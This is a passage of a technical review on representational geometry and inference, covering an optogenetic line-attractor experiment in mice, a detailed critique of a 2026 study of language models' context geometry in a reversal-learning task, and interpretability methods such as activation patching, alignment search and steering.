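Optogenetics allows a more direct intervention, because it makes chosen neurons respond to light. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) used it to test a line attractor in mice. A line attractor is a line of states in a network's activity. The activity can rest at any point on the line, and it returns to the line if pushed off to the side. The network can therefore store a quantity, such as the intensity of an internal state, as a position along the line.

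The neurons were in a region of the hypothalamus that contributes to aggression. Mice can't fight with their heads fixed under a microscope, so the recorded mice watched other mice fight, which produces similar activity. The researchers fitted a dynamical model to each mouse's activity and found a slow dimension, which lay along the supposed attractor, and a faster one at right angles to it. They then removed the other mice and stimulated five neurons at a time with two-second bursts of light, 20 seconds apart.

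The two dimensions lead to different predictions. If a burst adds one unit of activity and the activity decays with time constant *τ*, a fraction e^(−20/*τ*) remains when the next burst arrives 20 seconds later. With a time constant of 60 seconds (an illustrative value), 72 percent remains and the bursts add up. With 5 seconds, 2 percent remains and the bursts barely accumulate.

Both predictions held in mice. Stimulating neurons of the slow dimension in eight mice moved activity further along the line with each burst, until the activity levelled off after the third. Stimulating neurons of the fast dimension in seven mice pushed activity off the line, but it soon returned to about where it had been. If the researchers had first moved the activity along the line, it returned to the new position, not the original one. Stimulating random neurons that belonged to neither dimension did not move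 activity along either one.

Activity also accumulated in slow-dimension neurons that the light hadn't targeted, even after the researchers excluded any within 50 micrometres of a target. The neurons must therefore have influenced one another, which suggests that the attractor arises at least partly within this region. Recordings alone couldn't have ruled out that the activity merely followed a slow input from elsewhere.

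This experiment is a strong test of a dynamical mechanism because a model derived from one set of data predicted what stimulation would do in another. But the stimulation produced no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, so the experiment shows how the circuit maintains a state but not that the mouse acts on it. It also concerns a single variable, so it doesn't test whether a code is abstract.

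Researchers could in principle use the same approach to test whether an animal uses its context direction, by shifting hippocampal activity along that direction between trials. This would be harder than in the hypothalamus, where five neurons were enough. The hippocampal context code is spread over many neurons that also respond to the images, so researchers would probably have to raise the firing of some neurons and lower that of others, in the right proportions.

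## The 2026 reversal-learning study of language models

Experimenters can record every activation in a language model on every trial and then retrain the model to change its geometry, which they can't do with a hippocampus. Zeng and Wang did both in a June 2026 preprint. They compared the geometry of sessions with and without inference in open-weight models to test whether abstract geometry accompanies inference. They then trained the models separately on the task and on the geometry, and they offer the results as evidence that abstract geometry contributes to inference.

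### How often the models inferred

Four of the open-weight models come from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series and seven from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. They range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each completed 30 sessions, and in 328 of the 330 sessions the model passed the check that it had learned the rule. The models wrote no intermediate reasoning. Zeng and Wang gave a model the session so far plus the current word, and recorded its answer as "left" or "right", whichever it scored higher.

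The untrained models inferred in 16.2 percent of sessions, which would be 53 of the 328. Larger models inferred more often, with a correlation of 0.83 between the rate and the logarithm of the parameter count across the 11 models. Zeng and Wang call this an approximate power law, but they fitted a straight line against log size, which is a different relation, and 11 points are hardly enough to tell the two apart. Four proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast) generally inferred more often. The study has only behavioural data for them, because outsiders can't record their activations. All of these models are at least several months behind the current ones, so the rates are no guide to what newer models do.

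People inferred more often than the models, but the selection of participants exaggerates the gap. The study excluded 17 of the 58 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk because they scored below 80 percent overall, but it applied no such cutoff to the models. In a session of 13 blocks and about 305 trials, a flawless word-by-word learner makes four errors after each of the 12 switches and a couple at the start, for an accuracy of 84 percent. If that person also slips on 5 percent of the other trials, accuracy falls to 79 percent, just below the cutoff. Someone who infers the context and slips just as often scores 91 percent. The cutoff therefore removes mainly people who don't infer.

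Selection also accounts for much of the similarity between human and model behaviour in inference-present sessions, where Zeng and Wang call the two accuracy curves "strikingly isomorphic". They picked these sessions for high accuracy on the first new word after the error. Passing their test takes between 77 and 90 percent correct, depending on the number of switches. Accuracy on that word was above 90 percent for people and about 80 percent for models, so the models' average is about as low as the selection allows.

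The test also has a small loophole, because a model could sometimes pass by always answering the opposite of the last line. After the error, two of the three remaining words take the opposite response to the one just revealed, so such a model would be right two times in three on the first new word. In a session with 13 switches, it would pass about a third of the time. Nothing suggests that the models did this. Splitting accuracy by whether the new word shares its response with the error word would show whether they did.

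If the inference-present sessions averaged 80 percent on the first new word, the inference-absent sessions must have averaged about 38 percent to give the overall average of 45 percent. That is far above the near-zero score expected from a model that learned each word separately. The comparison that follows is therefore between sessions with more reliable inference and sessions with less reliable inference.

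### Context geometry with and without inference

Zeng and Wang recorded activations at two points in each trial. The baseline stage is the last token before the word appears, and the stimulus stage is the position just before the answer. They left out the embedding and the final layer, joined the remaining layers into one long vector, scaled it to length 1 and kept only trials that the model answered correctly. These are their averages for context:

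| Measure | Baseline, inference absent | Baseline, inference present | Stimulus, inference absent | Stimulus, inference present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| Parallelism score | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.468 | 0.549 |

At the stimulus stage, CCGP was higher by 0.090 with inference (95 percent interval 0.049 to 0.130) and the parallelism score by 0.081 (0.048 to 0.114). Both differences remain significant after correction for testing all 35 dichotomies, and they are fairly specific to context. With inference, the correct response became easier to decode but its coding directions became less parallel, and both CCGP and parallelism fell for reward. A general improvement in activation quality would not produce that pattern.

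The difference was largest in the top third of the layers, where CCGP was 0.155 higher with inference than without it, and decoding accuracy rose from 0.701 to 0.881. In the middle third, decoding accuracy was 0.708 without inference and 0.711 with it. Zeng and Wang describe the upper layers as a "hippocampal-like functional band". A simpler interpretation is that a network needs several layers to compare the current trial with earlier ones, so anything that depends on the comparison appears in later layers.

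The version of CCGP most relevant to the claim trains a context decoder on one pair of words and tests it on another. In the top third of the layers, the decoder scored 0.814 on the unseen pair without reliable inference and 0.916 with it. The parallelism score across words rose from 0.451 to 0.534.

So an abstract context code isn't sufficient for inference. Models that mostly failed to carry a switch over to new words still had a context direction that transferred between words four times in five. But nearly all the trials behind these scores came later in a block, when the context was settled, and the analysis excludes error trials. A model could have a good context direction on settled trials and still fail to infer a switch because its position along that direction doesn't move after a single error. One could test this by fitting the decoder on settled trials and using it to decode the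 context on the first new word after each switch, in whole blocks held out from fitting. At about 12 switches per session, the 328 sessions contain nearly 4,000 such trials.

### What the baseline scores measure

Baseline CCGP hardly measures abstraction, so the score of 0.884 in inference-absent sessions is not strong evidence against sufficiency, even though it is higher than the stimulus-stage score in sessions with inference.

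CCGP tests whether a context decoder transfers to a new combination of response and reward. At baseline, the current word hasn't appeared and the task draws it at random, so the activations can't reflect the response or the reward it will bring. Zeng and Wang confirm that decoding accuracy for the coming word's identity is close to chance at this stage. The four centroids for context 1 are therefore four estimates of the same point, as are the four for context 2, and a decoder fitted to three of them transfers to the fourth. This is why CCGP and ordinary decoding accuracy are within about 0.01 of each other in both baseline columns but far apart after the word appears.

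The baseline parallelism score has the same problem. All four context directions are one vector *v* plus sampling noise, and in a space with many dimensions the expected cosine between two of them is roughly

*S* / (*S* + *N*),

where *S* is the squared length of *v* and *N* is the total variance of the noise in each estimate. A score of 0.598 corresponds to a ratio *S*/*N* of 1.5, and 0.702 to a ratio of 2.4. The rise that Zeng and Wang interpret as a more regular geometry could simply be a stronger context signal.

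### Sessions or models?

To test whether sessions with and without inference differ, Zeng and Wang shuffled the labels "present" and "absent" across all sessions 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels produced a difference as large as the real one. The Methods do not mention restricting the shuffles to sessions from the same model. This is a serious weakness because larger models infer more often and may also have cleaner geometry for unrelated reasons.

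Suppose there are only two models, and the geometry of each is the same whether or not it infers:

| Model | Sessions with inference | Sessions without | Context CCGP in every session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 28 | 0.50 |
| Large | 20 | 10 | 0.70 |

CCGP averages 0.68 across the 22 sessions with inference and 0.55 across the 38 without. This difference of 0.13 is larger than the difference of 0.090 in the real data, and it would be highly significant under an unrestricted shuffle test, even though geometry and inference are unrelated within each model.

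The real data don't rule out this explanation. Context decoding accuracy at the stimulus stage rose significantly with model size. CCGP and parallelism also tended to rise with size, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.40, but neither correlation is significant with only 11 models. Any other lasting difference between models that correlates with inference could play the same role as size.

One result in the lowest third of the layers is a reason for caution, because Zeng and Wang's test found a significant difference there between sessions with and without inference, although neither group had a usable context code. Context decoding accuracy was 0.346 without inference and 0.449 with it (corrected p = 0.001). Both values are below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A strong word code can push ordinary decoding below chance, much as it does CCGP, because holding out a "baf" trial from context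 1 leaves slightly more "baf" trials from context 2 in the training data. The gap between the groups could come from a faint trace of context in the better sessions or from differences between models. Zeng and Wang don't count this result as abstract geometry.

Shuffling labels only within each model would remove the problem. Some of the smallest models may have no inference-present sessions and would drop out, so most of the evidence would come from the larger models.

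The same pooling affects an analysis of attention. Zeng and Wang measured how concentrated each model's attention was on recent trials and how that changed around a switch. Sessions with a larger change tended to have more parallel context directions (rank correlation 0.44 for attention at the reward tokens) and more inference. If the relation holds within models, it could be consistent with either side of the dispute. A model might make the inference by attending to the line that reveals the switch, then store the result in the context direction.

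### Controls and error trials

Several of the controls follow those in the recordings from patients. Context CCGP and parallelism remained higher in sessions with inference after removal of the activation features that responded most strongly to context, response or reward individually, so a few dominant features don't explain the result. The result also held when the activation vectors were matched in length between groups. This rules out overall magnitude as an explanation, though the main analysis had already scaled every vector to length 1.

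In another control, Zeng and Wang examined why context geometry weakens once the word appears. They removed the subspaces that code the word, the response and the reward from the stimulus-stage activations. Context CCGP and parallelism partly recovered, while removing the same number of random dimensions had no such effect. Context information therefore remains after the word appears but is mixed with other signals, as one would expect if the network were combining them to choose a response. Because they removed the subspaces from recorded activations after the model had answered, the control shows that an analyst can partly recover the context geometry but does not establish whether the network uses it.

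In sessions with inference, context geometry was weaker on trials the model got wrong, especially on the parallelism score. This may be weaker evidence than it appears, because the first trial after each switch is an error by design. The patient study left these trials out of its error analysis, but Zeng and Wang do not report leaving them out.

Including the forced errors would weaken the measured geometry even if the geometry were perfect on every trial. On a forced error, the network still represents the old context, but the analysis labels the trial with the new one. If a fraction *f* of the errors are forced and the network represents the true context on the others, the distance between the two context centroids is multiplied by 1 − 2*f*. With 12 forced errors and 12 others, *f* is one half and the distance is zero. Noise then determines the coding directions, and the parallelism score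 drops sharply.

Errors later in a block can have the same effect if the model represents the wrong context. This would link the context coordinate to behaviour, but the geometry would still be intact, with the wrong value on that coordinate. Averages over error trials can't distinguish this from a geometry that has broken down.

### Right angles and the hippocampus

Zeng and Wang describe the geometry as approximately orthogonal, with context and word identity on separate axes. But neither CCGP nor the parallelism score measures the angle between two variables, as the tilted example earlier showed. The three-dimensional plots aren't evidence of orthogonality either. Zeng and Wang use the difference between the two contexts' mean activations as one axis, then construct response and reward axes at right angles to it and to each other, so any data would look orthogonal. They note in the caption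 that the projections are for visualization only, but their wording elsewhere is stronger. Reporting the cosine between the context and word directions, with a suitable null, would take little extra work.

Zeng and Wang compared the models with published results from the hippocampus. They recorded no brain activity themselves, and their 41 human participants supplied only button presses. In both the models and the hippocampus, context is more abstract when the subject infers, but the two systems differ in several other effects. Before the stimulus appeared, context was abstract in the patients' hippocampus only with inference, whereas the models' context was easy to decode in both kinds of session. The grouping of stimuli by shared response also depended on inference in the hippocampus but was strong throughout in the models. Zeng and Wang acknowledge the baseline difference and attribute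 it to the prompt, which keeps the whole history available. That explanation is plausible, and it is also a reason to doubt that the two systems solve the task in the same way.

### What training can show

Observing sessions can't show whether a geometry helps inference or only accompanies it, so Zeng and Wang used training as an intervention. But training is a fat-handed intervention, because changing the weights can alter the geometry and the behaviour separately. The causal claim requires that the change in geometry cause the improvement in behaviour.

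Both experiments used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The results for the same base models were:

| | Base | Trained on task sequences | Trained on geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-present sessions | 16.2% | 76.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on the first new word after the error | 45% | 77% | 63% |

Zeng and Wang trained the models on task sequences to predict the correct response and the reward in complete sessions. They drew the words for training, validation and evaluation from separate pools and generated new sessions for each, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Averaged over all layers, context decoding accuracy rose from 0.750 to 0.869, CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666 and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638.

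The improvement in behaviour is unsurprising. The loss excluded the first trial after a switch, where the answer is unpredictable, but included the later trials with new words, which measure inference. Zeng and Wang also selected the best version of each model by its accuracy on those inference trials. The emergence of abstract context geometry is more informative, because the loss had no term for it. This result is equally consistent with the geometry being useful for the task and with it being a side effect of learning to track the context.

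Some of the increase in parallelism could also come from practice with the format. One could test this by training the models on equally long sessions in which each word reverses at its own random time. The models would get the same practice with words, responses and rewards, but would have no shared context to infer. If parallelism rose just as much, the increase would have little to do with inference.

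### The geometric loss, step by step

The more ambitious experiment tried to change the geometry directly. Zeng and Wang switched off the prediction of tokens and trained the models only with a loss they call GeoStruct. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on complete sessions and take the activation vector at each trial's word.
2. Sort these vectors into eight groups according to the true context, the correct response and the reward.
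3. Average each group, which gives eight centroids.
4. For context, subtract the centroids of the two contexts while holding response and reward fixed. There are four ways to fix them, so this gives four difference vectors. Do the same for response and for reward.
5. Penalize each set of four for pointing in different directions.
6. Adjust the trainable matrices to reduce the total penalty, and repeat with new sessions.

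In its simplest form the loss is

*L* = Σₖ Σ (1 − cos(*dᵢ*, *dⱼ*)),

where *k* runs over context, response and reward, and the inner sum runs over the six pairs of difference vectors for that variable. It reaches zero when all four vectors are parallel for each variable. The lengths of the vectors don't matter.

Inference-present sessions rose from 16.2 to 43.2 percent, a factor of 2.7, and accuracy improved on the later new words too. This deserves to be taken seriously. The models never received a penalty for answering "left" when they should have answered "right", yet they answered better. When Zeng and Wang applied the loss to different depths, the effect depended on the layer:

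| Layers under the loss | Gain in accuracy on the first new word | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 4.8 points | 0.100 |
| Middle third | 16.6 points | 0.005 |
| Upper third | 20.6 points | 0.005 |
| All | 17.8 points | 0.005 |

These tests pair each trained model with its own base version, so they avoid the pooling problem in the comparison of sessions. With 11 models, the smallest possible corrected p-value is about 0.004. All or nearly all of the models must have improved.

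### What else the loss teaches

The loss uses the true context to sort the trials. Zeng and Wang say the method needs no "additional annotations", but the context never appears in the text of a session, so the sorting supplies a label that the model would otherwise have to infer. If the activations carried no information about context, the difference vectors would reflect no systematic difference between the contexts, and no weights could make them all parallel. The network can lower the penalty only by inferring the context and representing it, so training with GeoStruct rewards inferring the context as well as coding it along parallel directions.

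The loss also uses the correct response, which is the answer to the task. This matters more than it may seem, because of what the difference vectors compare. The response to each word reverses with the context, so holding the response fixed while the context changes means switching to another word. With one assignment of rewards that fits the design, the four context differences are:

| Held fixed | Word in context 1 | Word in context 2 |
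|---|---|---|
| Left, 25 dollars | baf | dru |
| Left, 5 dollars | teq | zir |
| Right, 25 dollars | zir | baf |
| Right, 5 dollars | dru | teq |

Each row of the table compares two different words. In the geometry that is supposed to support inference, each activation is a word vector plus a context vector, so a change of context shifts all four words identically. Suppose the four word vectors have equal lengths and are orthogonal to one another and to the context vector, and a change of context moves the activity as far as a change of word does. The four differences in the table then have an average cosine of only 1/3, even though the context shift is identical, because each difference also includes a change of word.

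The response differences score worse. In context 1 they run from the words "baf" and "teq" to "zir" and "dru", and in context 2 they run in the opposite direction. The context vector cancels out of each difference, so the four difference vectors sum to zero and their average cosine is −1/3, the lowest value possible for four directions. The ideal word-plus-context geometry therefore scores poorly on GeoStruct.

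GeoStruct does give a high score to a box with context, response and reward along its edges. In such a box, switching from context 1 to context 2 moves "baf" and "zir" the same way along the context edge, but it moves "baf" from left to right along the response edge and "zir" from right to left. If context and response are equally strong, these two shifts are at right angles. The reported parallelism score wouldn't reveal this, because it is the best score from 24 pairings, which would come from the pairing that matches conditions by response.

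To make the response direction consistent, the network has to combine the word with the context to get the correct answer, a nonlinear step that the word-plus-context geometry doesn't include. GeoStruct therefore trains the models both to compute the answer and to represent it uniformly. Since the models already answer well on settled trials, their left and right activations probably already differ along the direction that the output layer reads. Aligning the remaining trials with that direction would improve the answers even if an abstract context code contributed nothing.

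Zeng and Wang's strongest reply is that applying the loss to the lower layers, with the same labels and sessions, helped little, so the labels alone can't be responsible. This has some force, but the lower layers may be unable to infer the context at all, in which case the labels couldn't help. The parallelism score in those layers rose only from 0.14 to 0.28 under training. A loss at a given layer also changes only the weights at or below it, so training on the lower third adjusts about a third of the network, while training on the upper third can adjust nearly all of it. The layer effect shows that GeoStruct works where the network can satisfy it, which both explanations predict.

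### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, so that the eight groups contain random trials, and train with the same loss for just as long. This would show how much of the gain comes from training itself. Even random rewards raised a Qwen2.5 mathematics model's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable feedback. Seven of Zeng and Wang's 11 models are also from the Qwen2.5 family.

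Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to test questions that the model had already seen in training. On newly generated calculation problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more broadly that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already elicits. In its experiments, the outcome of training on meaningless tokens depended sharply on whether they came with a mathematics instruction, and a Llama model showed the same pattern as a Qwen model. Memorized questions can't explain the reversal study's gains on sessions with random words. The broader account could, because the base models could already infer now and then, which gave random rewards something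 to reinforce.

Shuffling the labels removes both the information about the rule and the meaningful geometry. If the gain disappeared, we would know that the labels matter, but not whether parallelism does. Separating the two requires a loss that teaches the context without encouraging parallel directions. Each word would need its own context classifier, free to use its own direction, because a single linear readout shared by all four words pushes their context directions to be parallel. If models trained this way inferred as often as models trained with GeoStruct, the parallel directions would be unnecessary.

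Two changes to GeoStruct would also help. Training with the context, response and reward terms one at a time would show which produces the gain. The argument above suggests it may be the response term. Sorting trials by context and word would make the loss promote the geometry that Zeng and Wang actually propose, in which the context shift is the same for every word.

A further test would push the geometry in the opposite direction. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) trained image networks both for and against class selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds to one class more than to others. Its loss had a coefficient that promoted selectivity when positive and penalized it when negative. Promoting selectivity reduced accuracy quickly and much more than penalizing it did, a difference that training in only one direction would have missed. For the reversal task, one could keep the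 separate context classifiers and add a penalty on parallelism. If the geometry explains inference, models should show less inference when the context can be decoded equally well but is coded along unrelated directions.

Even with these controls, training would not show whether a trained model relies on its new geometry when it answers. Zeng and Wang never alter the activations while a model is running. Other studies have, including *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, which reports that removing a shared subspace impairs inference and restoring it recovers performance.

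No published reply or replication seems to have appeared. On 1 July 2026, the Hugging Face page for Zeng and Wang's preprint had no comments and linked to no models or datasets. Repeating the work should still be practical because the base models are public and the sessions are synthetic. Shuffling within models and excluding forced errors would need no further training.

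## Testing geometry by changing activations

An experimenter can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Unlike training with a loss such as GeoStruct, this gives the rest of the model no chance to adapt. These tests range from removing one direction to replacing every activation on the input.

### Removing a direction

Let *v* be a unit vector along the context direction. The context coordinate of an activation vector *x* is *v*·*x*. Ablation sets this coordinate to a fixed value *m* and keeps everything at right angles to *v*:

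*x*′ = *x* + (*m* − *v*·*x*)*v*.

The choice of *m* matters. Suppose the coordinate is about 9 in context 1 and 11 in context 2. Setting it to 0 removes the information about context, but it also gives later layers a value they never normally receive, and either change could cause errors. Setting it to the mean, 10, removes only the difference between the contexts. In the hypothetical attention head described earlier, a coordinate midway between the contexts gives equal weight to a word's trials under both rules, so accuracy should fall to chance for all four words.

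A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because many kinds of damage can cause it. Writing a chosen value back into the activations is more informative because it tests a prediction of a particular new answer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment of this kind by Engels and colleagues, who ablated a model's representations and wrote a circle for the days of the week into its activations.

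### Swapping activity between two runs

Activation patching takes the new value from another run of the same model. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on prompt A and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head's output or the residual stream at one position.
2. Run the model on prompt B, but give that component its stored activation from A.
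3. Compare the output with the model's normal output on B.

Patching a whole component can locate information but provides little evidence about its format. If input A is "teq" in context 2 and input B is "teq" in context 1, patching A's entire residual stream at the answer position in the last layer into B's run reproduces A's answer whatever the geometry.

A subspace swap transfers only part of the vector. For a single direction, it is

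*x*′ = *x*_B + (*v*·*x*_A − *v*·*x*_B)*v*.

The result has A's coordinate along *v* and matches B in every other respect.

Distributed alignment search learns which subspace to swap. Suppose two neurons encode context *c* and stimulus *s*, each +1 or −1, as *n*₁ = *c* + *s* and *n*₂ = *c* − *s*. Run A has *c* = *s* = −1 and activity (−2, 0), and run B has *c* = *s* = +1 and activity (2, 0). Copying *n*₁ from A to B changes both variables, and copying *n*₂ changes neither. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinate (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/√2, which depends only on context. Copying that coordinate from A to B gives (0, −2), which encodes A's context and B's stimulus.

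To find such a rotation in a real network, the experimenter needs a candidate algorithm. For the reversal task, it could have one variable for context and one for the word, which together determine the response. The algorithm supplies the answer that B's word should get under A's context. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights frozen, until the patched network's answers match the algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adds a learned mask, so the search also determines how many dimensions to use for the variable.

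Researchers usually measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all variables means every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. Imperfect scores should be compared with the score of a swap that has no effect. If the answer should stay the same for 70 percent of the pairs, such a swap scores 70 percent, so researchers should report accuracy separately for the pairs where the answer should change.

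A network can score perfectly and still use a different code from the one proposed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, found perfect alignments for two relations, equality between items and entailment between words. But the entailment representation could be decomposed into representations of the individual words, while the equality representation could not. Likewise, a "context" subspace in the reversal task could actually hold four separate word–response associations.

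### Steering along a curve

For variables with more than two values, an experimenter may want to move the activity gradually from one value to another. The standard method, linear steering, adds a growing multiple of the difference between the two values' centroids. This can fail if the centroids lie on a curve. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22 percent of the radius from the center, far from the activation for any day.

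In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions for the next one matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. A decoder trained to tell two neighbouring means apart worked only for means close to those two.

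They then tried to move the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500. Steering in a straight line towards the centroid for 700 moved the mean but made the predictions much too spread out. Steering along a smooth curve fitted through the centroids moved the mean and kept the standard deviation near 100. We would expect some spreading if the midpoint produced a blend of the two endpoints. An equal mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

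A second method followed a curve through the decoders' directions instead of the activations. It preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues also could not rebuild the joint surface for mean and standard deviation by adding the two separate curves. The effect of changing one variable therefore depended on the value of the other, unlike in the additive geometry proposed for context and stimulus.

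Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They measured how far the output probabilities strayed from the model's normal outputs, summed over the path:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

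On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far as the curved one. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line.

Some of this advantage comes from the method itself. The fitted curve runs through the average activation for each answer, so the output at those points is bound to look fairly normal. To address this, Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a sequence of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. This is better evidence, although they confined the search to 32 dimensions of the subspace they had used to fit the curve.

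The experiments also grouped activations by correct answer, in layer 28 of 32, so they tested the geometry of an answer the model had nearly finished computing. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they never manipulated an intermediate variable. Context would be such a variable in the reversal task.

They did find an effect for geometry that a model builds from its prompt. The prompt was a random walk on a hidden 5-by-5 grid of unrelated words, and steering the last token's activation moved the model's predictions smoothly across the grid. This is compatible with Lepori and colleagues' conclusion that such geometry is largely inert, because a model might be able to use a word's position on the grid to continue the walk but not to follow a new rule.

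### Replacing every activation on the input

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (August 2026) reported a more demanding test than editing one direction. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, they replaced a network's activations with vectors computed from a formula, then checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

The formula describes an input as a set of words, each paired with a role such as subject or object. Every word *i* has a vector *fᵢ* and its role has a vector *rᵢ*. The tensor product *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ* is the table of all products of a number from one vector with a number from the other. The full representation is

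*W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*,

where *W* is a matrix and *b* a constant vector. Adding word vectors alone would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation, and adding role vectors separately wouldn't help. The product keeps track of which word has which role. The alternative of a separate direction for every word in every position would, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out, require a hopelessly large number of directions.

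McCoy and colleagues fitted the vectors, *W*, and *b* to make the formula's output as close as possible to the network's own activations. The fit did not reward correct answers, which is an advantage over distributed alignment search.

In their largest experiment, they replaced the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in all layers and at all the input tokens that varied between examples. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, running short programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. With the best choice of roles, accuracy on each task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's. Other choices did worse, so the formula doesn't work with just any roles. This was clearer in smaller networks trained to reverse lists of letters, where roles that counted positions from the end of the list worked almost perfectly and roles that counted from the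 start gave a poor approximation.

High accuracy after the replacement doesn't show that the formula describes the activations exactly. In a separate experiment, a decoder reconstructed complex sentences with an accuracy of 0.71 from GPT-OSS's own activations and 0.96 from the formula's approximations, so the approximations encoded the sentences more cleanly than the activations they replaced. The formula also relied on role labels from a parser that McCoy and colleagues wrote for each task. For programs, a label could identify a token as the second letter in the list stored in a particular variable, which gives the formula information that the model has to work out for itself.

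Partial edits address this concern because they leave most of the original activations in place. To change "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's contribution for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its contribution as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if it had been given the second sentence. Across 31 types of edit, the intended change occurred 90.3 percent of the time on average. Editing only the target token worked nearly as well for changing a word but much less well for changing its role. Information about structure therefore appears to be spread over many tokens, and a test that edits only one can miss it.

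In every task except arithmetic, the formula also worked for word–role pairs that were not used to fit it. If the network had stored each pair as an unrelated pattern, a formula fitted to some pairs could not have predicted the others.

This systematic code need not be abstract as measured by the parallelism score. Before *W* is applied, changing a word's role from *r*₁ to *r*₂ moves the representation by *f* ⊗ (*r*₂ − *r*₁). For two words with vectors *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ, the cosine between these shifts equals the cosine between *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ. If the word vectors are orthogonal, so are the shifts, and a decoder for role trained on one word would fail on the other. The network could still handle new combinations if later stages can read the product. A successful replacement is therefore evidence for a compositional code, but it doesn't show that the coding directions are parallel.

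*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a simpler, additive formula, in which an entity's activation is the sum of a part for its name and a part for its role. Addition is enough when each vector represents one entity. It is also enough on a single trial of the reversal task, where a vector has to represent only one word and one context. But the model's record of the session has to link each word to a response under each rule, which requires something more like the product.

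### Dormant pathways

A subspace swap can change an answer through a path that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates. The first is +1 in context 1 and −1 in context 2, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second determines the answer but is 0 for every input.

Now swap along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, from a trial at (−1, 0) into a trial at (1, 0). The two trials differ by −√2 along *v*, so the patched vector is

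(1, 0) − √2·(1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1).

The second coordinate is now −1, which may reverse the answer. This coordinate is normally dormant, but the swap changed it by carrying over a real difference in the unread coordinate. A search that rewards reversed answers can find this diagonal even though context doesn't influence the network's normal answers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition, and that the examples found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the swaps.

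One can check for this possibility by removing from *v* any component that later weights ignore, then repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves only the second coordinate, which is the same in both trials, so the swap has no effect. If the network normally used the direction, the swap would still have an effect. Taking *v* from the difference between centroids also helps, because in the example that difference lies entirely along the first coordinate, so the swap leaves the dormant second coordinate unchanged.

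### Maps that do the computing

Distributed alignment search usually allows only linear maps from activations to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this limit, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. They also reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

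Different inputs normally produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the answer the algorithm requires, and produce a new activation that makes the network output that answer. The map has then done the computation, and the network has supplied little more than distinguishable states.

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this result but could miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be. In practice, the restriction may miss little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. The curved codes of 2026 don't obviously change this. The weekday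 circle is curved, but it lies in a flat subspace, so a linear swap of the whole subspace would exchange one day for another.

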